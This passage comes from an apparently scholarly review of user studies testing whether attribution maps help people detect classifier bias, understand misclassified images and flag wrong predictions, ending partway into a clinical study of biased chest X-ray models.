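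### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the similarity measures. They created artificial maps for a classifier that relies on a stripe, some perfect and some pure noise, and scored both. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Because both measures give perfect maps and noise nearly the same score, they are not much use for judging real maps.

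This criticism may not fully apply to the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues checked their index on pairs of random images and got scores below 0.00023, whereas Cardozo and colleagues got nearly 1 for noise. The index seems to depend heavily on how researchers set it up, so its values mean little without such a check on the same images.

Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human user with a second neural network. They trained 100 biased and 100 normal classifiers on computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the spurious signal. They trained the second network on maps from 70 classifiers of each kind. They then tested whether it could tell from a single map if a classifier outside that training set was biased, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

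With Integrated Gradients maps, the second network was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional scenes. On those scenes, it did just as well with images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person looking at these maps sees no obvious sign of bias.

So the maps can contain evidence of a bias even when people get nothing from them. This weakens the claim that the methods themselves are ineffective, but it is little help to the engineer with the knee X-rays. The second network learned from 140 classifiers labeled as biased or unbiased, and the biased ones all relied on the same signal it would face in the test. The engineer has only one classifier and doesn't know whether it is biased. The images in the experiment were also far simpler than X-rays.

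### Pooling many maps

People who look at maps one at a time can easily miss a signal that appears in only some of the images. Several methods therefore combine many maps before anyone looks at them. The best known is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. It computes a map for every image, usually by layer-wise relevance propagation, and groups similar maps together. Ideally, each group corresponds to one of the classifier's strategies. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it on a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

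In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and as few as ten of these did not follow the link between signal and label. A biased classifier can score very well on validation images from such a dataset. One classifier of breast tissue was right on 99% of its validation images but only 55% of a balanced test set, because it relied on a colour tint that differed between two hospitals.

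SpRAy worked well when the signal was the brightness of the background in simple artificial pictures, and at least 82% of the images in every group belonged there. It did much worse on photographs of faces in which bolder watermarks were correlated with smiling. Only 20% and 58% of the images it placed in the two rare groups belonged there. When the signal was a person's gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups.

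The successes also took a lot of expert work. Automatic sorting almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps as points and drew the boundaries by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the signal could have got the same results. They found that maps that made sense to a person did not necessarily sort well, while poor-looking maps of the artificial pictures often sorted very well. Cardozo and colleagues also found that a map can be informative without being readable.

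Poor groups can make it harder to repair a biased classifier, because several repair methods need to know which images contain the signal. One such method penalises the network for responding to the signal. In one version of the smiling task, average accuracy over the four combinations of label and watermark rose from 51% to 69% when this method used the true groups, but only to 57% when it used the groups from SpRAy.

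Some of SpRAy's apparent failures look better from an engineer's point of view. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures, all from one class. It sorted the hair photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions because they wanted labels for the signals they had chosen. But nobody had planted the bar or the background colours, so they may well be the kind of unknown signal Adebayo and colleagues were asking about. Without correct labels for these signals, though, nobody could measure how reliably SpRAy had found them.

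SpRAy has a further weakness, which is that it compares maps by position. If a watermark moves from corner to corner, its maps are likely to end up in several groups. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, sort by meaning instead. A segmentation program first marks the named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". The method then averages the attribution $A_p$ over the $Z_i$ pixels of each part $i$:

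$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{part } i} A_p$$

A Segment Attribution Table lists the parts of an image in order of their influence on the classifier. Averaging the tables for many images shows which parts influence it most in general.

To test this, Hinns and Martens trained classifiers to tell zebras from horses and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once it was on 15% of the zebra photographs, which is close to the frequency of the copyright notices on the horse photographs. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebra photographs had the watermark, so the tables revealed the shortcut before it affected accuracy much.

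However, the watermark was a known signal. Hinns and Martens included "watermark" in the list of 12 parts they gave the segmentation program to find, and they calculated the tables from test images that all had a watermark. A second experiment comes closer to the engineer's situation. It used photographs of actions that usually happen in one setting, such as climbing on rock or diving under water. Hinns and Martens summarised three actions for each of two classifiers, one trained on more varied settings. The person performing the action came first in only one of the six summaries. A user could find that odd without suspecting rock in particular.

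The approach still depends on a program that can find and name the relevant part. Adebayo and colleagues had tried an earlier segmentation method for a similar purpose, but it separated the hospital tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Newer programs are probably much better at finding a tag, but a blurred background would still appear in the table only as "background".

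## Experiments on understanding misclassified images

Most of the errors in the previous experiments had causes that researchers planted or chose in advance, such as snow behind the wolves. Only a few experiments have tested whether attribution maps help people understand the many errors that researchers did not set up, and their results seem to conflict. In two, maps did not help or did harm, while in others people predicted a classifier's errors better with maps than without.

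### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) asked crowd workers to guess which wrong label a classifier had given an image. The classifier labelled about 79% of ImageNet images correctly, and Shen and Huang picked images at random from those it got wrong. Workers saw an image with its true label, read that "a computer algorithm misidentified this image as something else", and chose the wrong label from five options. One option was the classifier's answer. Shen and Huang drew the other four at random from ImageNet's thousand labels, excluding the true one, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

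Some workers also saw five maps of the image together. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the classifier's output when a black mask covers everything else. These three maps left 20%, 40% and 50% of the image visible. A short text explained how to read each kind of map. Shen and Huang reasoned that naming the classifier's wrong answer, unlike naming the object in the image, requires some idea of how the classifier works, so a good explanation should make it easier.

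They ran the experiment twice. The first time, they showed half of 200 images with maps and the other half without, and collected nine answers per image. Workers could take part in both conditions, and 36 of the 45 did. The second time, they used 200 new images, showed every image in both conditions, and let each worker take part in only one condition. Five workers per image answered with maps and five without, for a total of 42 people in one condition and 63 in the other.

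Workers were less accurate with maps in both experiments. Their accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without in the first (p < .05), and 63% with maps and 73% without in the second (p < .01).

To find out where the harm fell, Shen and Huang looked through 1,000 misclassified images and sorted them by the probable cause of the error:

- In errors about part of the object, the classifier seems to have used only a fragment. It labelled a restaurant as a rickshaw, perhaps because the dome resembles a rickshaw's canopy.
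- In errors about another object, the picture contains several things and the classifier named a different one from the official label.
- In errors of similar appearance, the true class and the wrong class look alike.
- In errors of learned context, the classifier named something that usually appears in such a scene, such as a shower curtain in a bathroom that has none.
- In the last group, the official label itself may be wrong.

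These are the percentages of correct guesses for each type, with the number of images in brackets:

| Type of error | First experiment, maps | First experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 77 (29) | 76 (25) | 57 (44) | 52 (44) |
| Another object | 83 (23) | 77 (10) | 74 (20) | 71 (20) |
| Similar appearance | 71 (28) | 87 (47) | 66 (112) | 84 (112) |
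| Learned context | 54 (15) | 75 (12) | 41 (18) | 59 (18) |
| Wrong official label | 71 (5) | 78 (6) | 67 (6) | 77 (6) |
| All images | 73 (100) | 81 (100) | 63 (200) | 73 (200) |

Only the differences for similar appearance and learned context were statistically significant, and they were significant in both experiments. Similar appearance accounted for most of the drop in correct answers because it was so common. In the second experiment, maps reduced the workers' correct answers by the equivalent of about 21 of the 200 images overall, and by 20 on the similar-appearance images alone. The smaller loss on learned context roughly offset the small gains on the first two types.

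### Did the design cause the harm?

The first experiment used different images with and without maps, and the mix of errors differed between the two halves. The half without maps included 47 lookalikes, compared with 28 in the half with maps, and lookalikes were the easiest type for workers without maps. This imbalance matters little. If each half had contained the same mix of errors as all 200 images together, accuracy would have been about 72% with maps and 80% without, which is still a gap of 8 points. However, images of the same type could also have differed in difficulty.

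The second experiment removed that problem by using the same images in both conditions, but it compared different people. Only 42 workers gave the 1,000 answers in the condition with maps, and the significance test treated images, rather than workers, as the independent observations. A few careless people who answered many questions could have lowered the average. In the first experiment, mostly the same people worked in both conditions. The two experiments have different flaws but found nearly the same loss, so I doubt that either flaw produced it.

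The random options are a more serious limitation. Suppose the classifier has labelled a photograph of a kit fox "red fox", and the other options are "teapot", "minivan", "jellyfish" and "violin". A worker can answer correctly without knowing anything about the classifier, by choosing the option that looks most like a kit fox. This probably explains why workers without maps answered correctly for 84% to 87% of the lookalikes. Maps can add little to such a guess, but they can easily make it harder. This is particularly true when a worker earns five cents for the whole task and has five maps to read, three of which black out half or more of the picture.

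The experiments are therefore good evidence that maps can lead people away from a sound common-sense guess. They are much weaker evidence about whether maps would help someone choose among several plausible wrong labels, such as five breeds of terrier, when common sense is not enough. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that showing all the maps together may have hidden the benefit of the best one, and that 200 images is a small sample when the classifier misclassifies more than 10,000 in ImageNet's validation set alone.

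Workers could see the maps while they guessed the classifier's answer, which should have favoured the maps. Any clues to the answer in a map would have raised accuracy even if workers learned nothing about the classifier in general, but accuracy fell.

The result for learned context is surprising because, in the experiments with huskies and wolves, maps helped people discover that a classifier relied on the background. The result comes from only a few images (18 in the second experiment), but the task also differed. Participants in the husky experiments saw a series of images and could notice that the map repeatedly marked snow. Shen and Huang's workers saw the classifier's mistakes one at a time, with no practice examples to show what it usually did. A map of a single bathroom can't reveal a pattern, and a worker can guess "shower curtain" from the room without it.

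### Two kinds of fox

Colin and colleagues chose their third test to see whether Shen and Huang's result would hold up in a better-controlled experiment. They used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet. The two classes were kit fox and red fox. The procedure was the same as for the huskies, and the classifier was again wrong about half of the images. In the instructions, they told participants that the AI was imperfect and had labeled half of the images "red fox" and the other half "kit fox".

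These are the accuracies of the 241 participants, in per cent:

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Mean | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps (baseline) | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 59.9 | |
| Plain gradient map | 61.7 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.4 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times Input | 50.0 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 50.3 | 55.0 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 0.93 |
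| Occlusion | 51.0 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated maps (control) | 60.7 | 59.2 | 48.5 | 56.1 | 0.94 |

No method beat the baseline, and the differences among the eight groups were not statistically significant (F(7,233) = 1.26, p ≈ 0.27). Colin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is useful for understanding these errors.

A result like this cannot prove that the maps had no effect at all. The 30 or so people in each group gave about 630 answers. If every answer were independent and the true accuracy were 60%, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

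$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{630} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{630}} = 0.028$$

and the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or 5.4 percentage points. Sampling error alone can therefore hide any difference smaller than about 5 points. This figure is a lower bound. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which makes the real margin wider, and a test that allows for several comparisons demands a larger difference still. Even a method that truly added 5.4 points would fail to reach significance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of showing up, it would need to add nearly 8.

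The data for the plain gradient map are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a benefit of about 5 points. Users of the six methods together averaged 56.7%, about 3 points below the baseline, with a margin of error of at least 4 points. If the methods all have roughly the same effect on this task, they are unlikely to help by more than about a point. By comparison, Grad-CAM added 21 points on the huskies.

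Grad-CAM's loss of 6.3 points on the foxes is slightly larger than the 5.4-point margin of error, and a real loss would fit Shen and Huang's findings. But the worst of seven groups is likely to show a gap of about this size by chance. Users of SmoothGrad and Gradient times Input started at 50% and finished above the baseline group, but the margin of error for a single session is more than 9 points, so neither the poor start nor the apparent recovery is strong evidence of an effect.

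On the foxes, the spread of individual scores shows no sign that a sizeable minority worked out what the classifier was doing, with or without maps. The F value and group means imply that participants' scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Chance alone would produce nearly 11 points if each person gave 21 independent answers at 57% accuracy. On the huskies, the same calculation gives 14 points, against about 10 from chance, as one would expect if some people had found the background rule and others had not.

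### A test that nobody passed

The baseline group scored about 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the null result. The group also made no lasting progress, scoring 58.8% in both the first and last sessions. People who studied leaves without maps had improved from 70% to 79% over the same number of images.

Fifteen examples may be too few to teach anyone how this network confuses two foxes, whatever explanation comes with them. No one has yet found an explanation that raises scores on this test, which would show that the test can detect a useful one. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure with concept-based explanations, which also failed to beat the baseline. The fox experiment therefore does not show whether attribution maps failed because they are weak or because the lesson was too short or too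 hard.

It also covers only one pair of animals and one network. Choosing a pair that the network often confuses favours classes that look very similar. Mistaking a restaurant for a rickshaw is a different kind of error. On errors of that kind, Shen and Huang's workers did no worse with maps, and perhaps slightly better.

### Predicting hits and misses

A third experiment did find a small benefit. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. The network could report several objects in one image, so it could miss an animal that was there or report one that was not.

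There were 14 test pictures, seven for each animal. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in four, and falsely reported it in four. For each test picture, participants studied 12 similar training pictures and the network's results for them, which included three misses and three false reports. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps of these examples, and half saw the network's numerical scores, so each participant saw only maps, only scores, both, or neither. Nobody saw a map of the test picture. Participants earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

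People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not see them (p = .045). The numerical scores made no clear difference. With or without maps, people were only slightly confident in their answers.

Participants predicted the network's successes much more accurately than its failures. Averaged over all conditions, they were right about 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false reports and 36.7% of the misses. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time on both kinds of error. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in 43%.

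Alqaraawi and colleagues do not print these figures separately for people without maps, but the numbers they do give allow an estimate. Their conclusion puts accuracy at 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the people who had maps. If the two halves of the sample were equal in size, the rest follows by subtraction:

| Outcome | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 79% | 80% |
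| False report | 45% | 49% |
| Miss | 30% | 44% |

The estimated figures average to the published 55.1% and 60.7%, so they are at least consistent. If they are right, nearly all of the benefit came from errors, and mostly from the misses. This is the opposite of what Shen and Huang's results would suggest.

I would not put much weight on the gain, because there were only four misses and one or two unusual pictures could account for it. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate outcomes. They had not fully balanced the order of the pictures, and they included no pictures in which the animal was absent and the network correctly did not detect it. They also noted that the maps of missed animals were nearly useless as explanations because they highlighted very little. If maps did help people predict misses, people probably learned to predict them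 from the other examples.

The maps changed what people noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, participants with maps mostly named things that a map can mark, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. These made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% among participants without maps, who mentioned the background or colour more often. However, participants with maps were less than 6 points better at prediction.

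### People who expect the classifier to be right

The clearest evidence that maps can help with errors comes from *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from the observation that people who know nothing about a classifier assume it will label images as they would, which it calls belief projection. Someone who can tell that a picture shows a barn expects the classifier to label it "barn", and will therefore predict the classifier's correct answers well and its errors badly.

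In the main comparison, participants saw a photograph and two labels and chose the one that a ResNet-50 had given. When the network was wrong, the options were the true label and the network's wrong answer. The 76 people without explanations predicted 85.3% of the network's correct answers and 32.5% of its errors. Another 66 people, who saw a map and four example photographs for each question, predicted 78.9% of the correct answers and 44.0% of the errors. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but the set contained twice as many errors as correct answers. With equal numbers of each, the gain would have been about half as large.

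That comparison does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) separated them by comparing four groups of 40 people, who saw maps, examples, both or neither. The study also included natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but that a classifier confidently gets wrong. For example, the network misclassified an accordion as a "vacuum" in an ordinary photograph and as a "breastplate" in an adversarial one.

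The coefficients of their statistical model imply the following accuracies for a typical participant and a typical category:

| Photograph | No explanation | Maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% |
| Adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% |

An improvement from 27% to 44% on ordinary errors is evidence that maps help only if people got better at recognising which pictures the classifier will get wrong. They could also predict more errors by becoming more suspicious of the classifier in general.

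Folke and colleagues fitted a model that measures accuracy $p$ on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On ordinary errors, maps raised the log-odds that people correctly predicted the classifier's answer by 0.72. On ordinary photographs that the classifier got right, maps lowered them by 0.70. So people moved away from the true label by almost the same amount whether the classifier was right or wrong. The changes in percentage points look unequal only because a given shift in log-odds changes a percentage near 97% much less than one near 27%. Yang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with a rise of 0.49 on errors and a fall of 0.43 on correct answers.

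On this measure, the maps made people more suspicious without making them better at telling ordinary errors from correct answers. Other measures would make the maps look only slightly better. But on adversarial images the log-odds rose by 1.01, clearly more than on ordinary errors, so the maps probably carried some information about the adversarial errors. Folke and colleagues suggest that in adversarial cases the classifier attends to strange features, and that a map lets people see this.

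General suspicion of a classifier is useful when people trust it too much and it is often wrong, but less useful when the classifier is good. If the figures in the table held for a classifier that labels about 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, people would correctly predict 93.8% of its answers without maps and 92.1% with them. Even with maps, people predicted fewer than half of the errors, although they had only two labels to choose from.

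### Counting the studies

Müller's wider review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, found in a search that ended in February 2024. Of these studies, 47 compared giving people attribution maps with giving them no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55% of the 47, some null result in 70% and some harm in 30%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. They are only a rough guide, since Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical tests.

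Müller's review groups the studies by what participants had to understand. Müller finds the most consistent benefits for bias detection, but none for understanding why a classifier gets images wrong. On misclassified images, Müller cites three publications, by Shen and Huang, Colin and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues.

The last two are not independent. The table of results in *CRAFT* reprints the baseline, the control group and all six attribution methods from the earlier experiment, number for number, and adds new groups only for the concept-based explanations. Müller's own summary table even records the same fox data in two different ways, as a null effect under Colin and colleagues and as a harm under Fel and colleagues. The evidence that attribution maps do not help with misclassifications therefore comes from two research teams and three experiments. (The two publications share their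 husky data as well, but the case for bias detection also rests on several other teams.)

The overall finding also depends on how one categorizes the studies. Müller places the experiments by Alqaraawi, Folke and Yang and their colleagues in another category, on understanding which image features affect the classification. Yet participants in Folke and colleagues' experiment had to predict the wrong labels of misclassified pictures, which is very close to the task Shen and Huang set. If those studies counted as tests of misclassification, the results would be mixed instead of uniformly negative. Müller acknowledges having had to infer these categories from the tasks and that others might categorize the studies differently.

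In a separate part of the review, on the accuracy of the AI, Müller finds that when the task is about the AI, maps mostly help with incorrect predictions and tend to be useless or harmful with correct ones. This seems at first to contradict the verdict on misclassifications. The finding draws on Folke and colleagues and on Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), among other studies. The latter paper, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposes that people read a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves, so a map that marks something unexpected gives them a reason to doubt that the classifier will agree with them.

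Müller resolves the contradiction by arguing that maps help when a bias or a spurious signal caused the error, but not when the competing classes look alike. This explanation fits the results for the huskies and the foxes, and the stronger effect on adversarial images. It does not fit Shen and Huang's finding, which the review also reports, that workers guessed errors of learned context less well with maps. Those errors are a kind of bias, so by Müller's explanation the maps should have helped.

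People's prior beliefs may explain more. In the experiments by Yang, Folke and their colleagues, people initially expected the classifier to be correct, so anything that made them doubt it improved their predictions of its errors. Shen and Huang told workers that every picture had been misclassified. The workers only had to work out which wrong label the classifier had given, so doubting it could not help them. In the fox experiment, most participants probably could not confidently tell the two species apart, so they had no strong expectation for a map to correct.

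If this is right, both of Müller's findings can be true, because maps can make people readier to expect an error without helping them understand why it happened or what the wrong answer will be. Alqaraawi and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their participants overrated the network, and the gain seems to have come from predicting its errors. But general doubt should also have made them worse at predicting its successes, and apparently it did not.

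An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling people which images the classifier got wrong, offering them several plausible wrong labels, and comparing errors caused by a bias with errors between classes that look alike. If Müller is right, maps should still help with errors caused by a bias. If the benefit comes from doubt, maps should help with neither kind of error. Shen and Huang came closest to this experiment, but the wrong labels they offered were implausible, and they included very few context errors.

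## Using attribution maps to tell wrong predictions from right ones

Shen and Huang told their workers that the classifier had mislabelled every picture. A doctor who receives a classifier's reading of an X-ray, by contrast, has to decide whether it is wrong, which is error flagging. Unlike error explanation, error flagging requires some information about the true answer, and an attribution map describes only the classifier. People who recognise the object can compare it with the label and ignore the map. A map would be most valuable when they can't recognise what the image shows, as with an unfamiliar dog breed or a faint shadow on an X-ray.

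### Why a map might give an error away

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that developers of medical classifiers often show a map with every prediction because they expect doctors to notice if the model has relied on an irrelevant part of the image. The evidence developers offer does not always test this expectation. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 93% focused wholly or partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review could not show whether maps of misclassified images look different.

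The safeguard works only if the maps of wrong predictions look different from the maps of right ones, and users notice the difference and reject the wrong label. Even faithful maps may not differ in this way. When the toy wolf classifier correctly labels a wolf on snow, its map highlights the snow. The map also highlights the snow when the classifier mislabels a husky on snow, so it exposes the bias in both photographs without showing which label is wrong.

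Two numbers describe how well a person flags errors: the share of right predictions the person accepts, $a_R$, and the share of wrong predictions the person accepts, $a_W$. If the classifier is right on a fraction $q$ of the images, the person judges correctly on a fraction

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

If maps raise the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels, $a_R$ and $a_W$, by the same amount $\delta$, people's accuracy changes by $(2q-1)\delta$, where $q$ is the classifier's accuracy. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, raising both rates by 5 percentage points makes people 4 points more accurate, although they catch fewer errors. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when people are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The difference $a_R - a_W$ is a better measure of that ability, since it is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong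 labels equally often.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled images correctly. The network was a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the one in the fox experiment. About half the participants judged ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the image, the network's label and its confidence (the probability it gave that label). Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of it.

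Each participant was in one of five groups of 30 to 35 people. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw attribution maps, from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation. A fourth group saw maps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture, by the network's own measure. Participants answered 40 questions, including ten easy ones used to exclude inattentive people.

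The network had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered with tiny, calculated changes so that the network would get them wrong. These are the percentages of labels that each group accepted on the unaltered images:

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
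|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 | 39 | 75 | 58 |
| Grad-CAM map | 89 | 41 | 78 | 61 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 87 | 40 | 79 | 68 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 84 | 40 | 71 | 54 |
| Similar training images | 89 | 37 | 80 | 67 |

On ImageNet, the maps barely changed how well people separated right labels from wrong ones. People accepted right labels more often than wrong ones by 46 percentage points without maps, 48 with Grad-CAM and 47 with extremal perturbation. On dogs, this gap was 17 points both without maps and with Grad-CAM, but fell to about 12 with extremal perturbation, whose users accepted 4 points more of the right labels and 9 points more of the wrong ones. Each percentage for dogs comes from 300 to 350 answers, so differences below about 7 points could easily be chance. All the changes with Grad-CAM were that small, but the 9-point rise in accepted wrong labels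 with extremal perturbation was probably not chance.

The results were even worse for the adversarial dog pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that any added explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. Their averages imply that people correctly rejected about 68% of these wrong labels with confidence scores alone, 65% with Grad-CAM and 59% with extremal perturbation. Over all the dog pictures, people shown extremal perturbation maps were significantly less accurate than people shown no explanation (56.7% against 61.7%). Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%, higher than any group's average.

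Nguyen and colleagues think the dog maps failed because they often highlighted a broad region of the body rather than a feature that distinguishes the breed. On ImageNet, the maps also often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A person who doesn't know what a Gordon setter looks like can't tell from a red patch on the dog's chest whether the label is right.

Their estimates for the natural mix of images look much more favourable. They weighted the results by how often each type of image occurs in ImageNet and concluded that people would be right 88.8% of the time with the best maps, against 84.8% with confidence scores alone. The formula above explains how this can happen even if people detect errors no better. The network labels most ImageNet pictures correctly and confidently. Grad-CAM users accepted 98% of these labels and people without maps accepted 92%,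 which accounts for most of the gain. Each of these two percentages comes from only about 100 answers, so the gain could be due to chance.

An automatic rule could accept the network's label whenever its confidence is above a fixed threshold. With the best threshold, this rule would be right on 80.8% of ImageNet pictures and 81.1% of dogs, though the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data, which slightly overstates its accuracy. People did better than the rule on ImageNet, where they know most of the objects. On dogs, people who saw confidence scores alone or with any of the heatmaps did worse than the rule, so those who saw heatmaps would have done better to ignore them and apply the threshold.

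Machine-learning experts did no better with maps than lay people had. Five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who knew attribution methods well used Grad-CAM to judge whether a classifier had labeled ImageNet pictures correctly, and their judgments were correct for 68% of the pictures. Six others, who saw similar training images instead, were correct for 77%. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and every expert had one of the two aids, so the experiment doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

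### Picking the right map out of four

In the dog experiment, people could still use the breed name. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed the names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Its 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. When Grad-CAM explained predictions of bird species, they believed 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones. For ImageNet pictures, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues interpret the high belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one has already been told.

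These figures show that the maps did not make people wary, but they do not show that the maps caused the belief, because no group worked without explanations. A participant with neither a name nor a map would have had nothing to judge. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the rating questions, because people differ widely when they rate a vague concept numerically. That criticism concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but it could also apply to ratings of confidence in a heatmap.

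Kim and colleagues relied more on a second task, which involved no ratings. Participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and picked the one for the true class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong.

The 71.2% is less impressive when compared with another result from the same study. Participants also had to say which of the four classes the classifier had predicted, and they were correct 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. So they could often recognise the predicted class, perhaps because its map looked more coherent. If they simply took the class with the most convincing map to be the true one, they would do well only when the classifier was right. When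 it was wrong, the maps helped them somewhat in identifying its prediction but gave them almost no help in identifying the bird.

Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 10.9 percentage points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars, and 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses.

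### How a map raises agreement

The finding that people accept more wrong labels when shown maps seems to conflict with the experiments by Yang, Folke and their colleagues, in which maps made people more suspicious of a classifier. The results probably differ because of what people knew when they saw the map. Participants in those experiments could usually recognise the object and had to predict the classifier's label before seeing it, so an odd map could make them doubt the obvious answer. In error flagging, people see the label and the map together, so someone who doesn't know the right answer can take the map as a justification of the label, even though a map that highlights a dog supports any other breed as well as it supports "Gordon setter".

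This would mean people respond to how sensible a map looks. The dog experiment offers some support. People shown maps unrelated to the classifier accepted labels about 4 percentage points less often than people shown no maps, whether the labels were right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues blame the poor quality of those maps. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it is consistent with sensible-looking maps leading people to accept labels and odd ones leading people to reject them. Neither response helps people spot errors unless a map's appearance depends on whether the label is correct.

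Other kinds of explanation have this problem too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became more accurate when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Müller's review lists several image studies in which maps increased agreement without improving accuracy.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

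Perhaps crowd workers accept wrong labels because they do not know which part of an image a classifier should use. Clinicians know to look for pneumonia in the lungs. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such knowledge keeps clinicians from accepting wrong labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US regulators hoped clinicians would spot flaws in medical AI, so they had asked developers to make its logic transparent for clinicians to review.

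The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients alone and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from an ordinary model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions, and the other 231 did not.

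Alone, the clinicians were right about 73.0% of the diagnoses. With the models, these were the percentages:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

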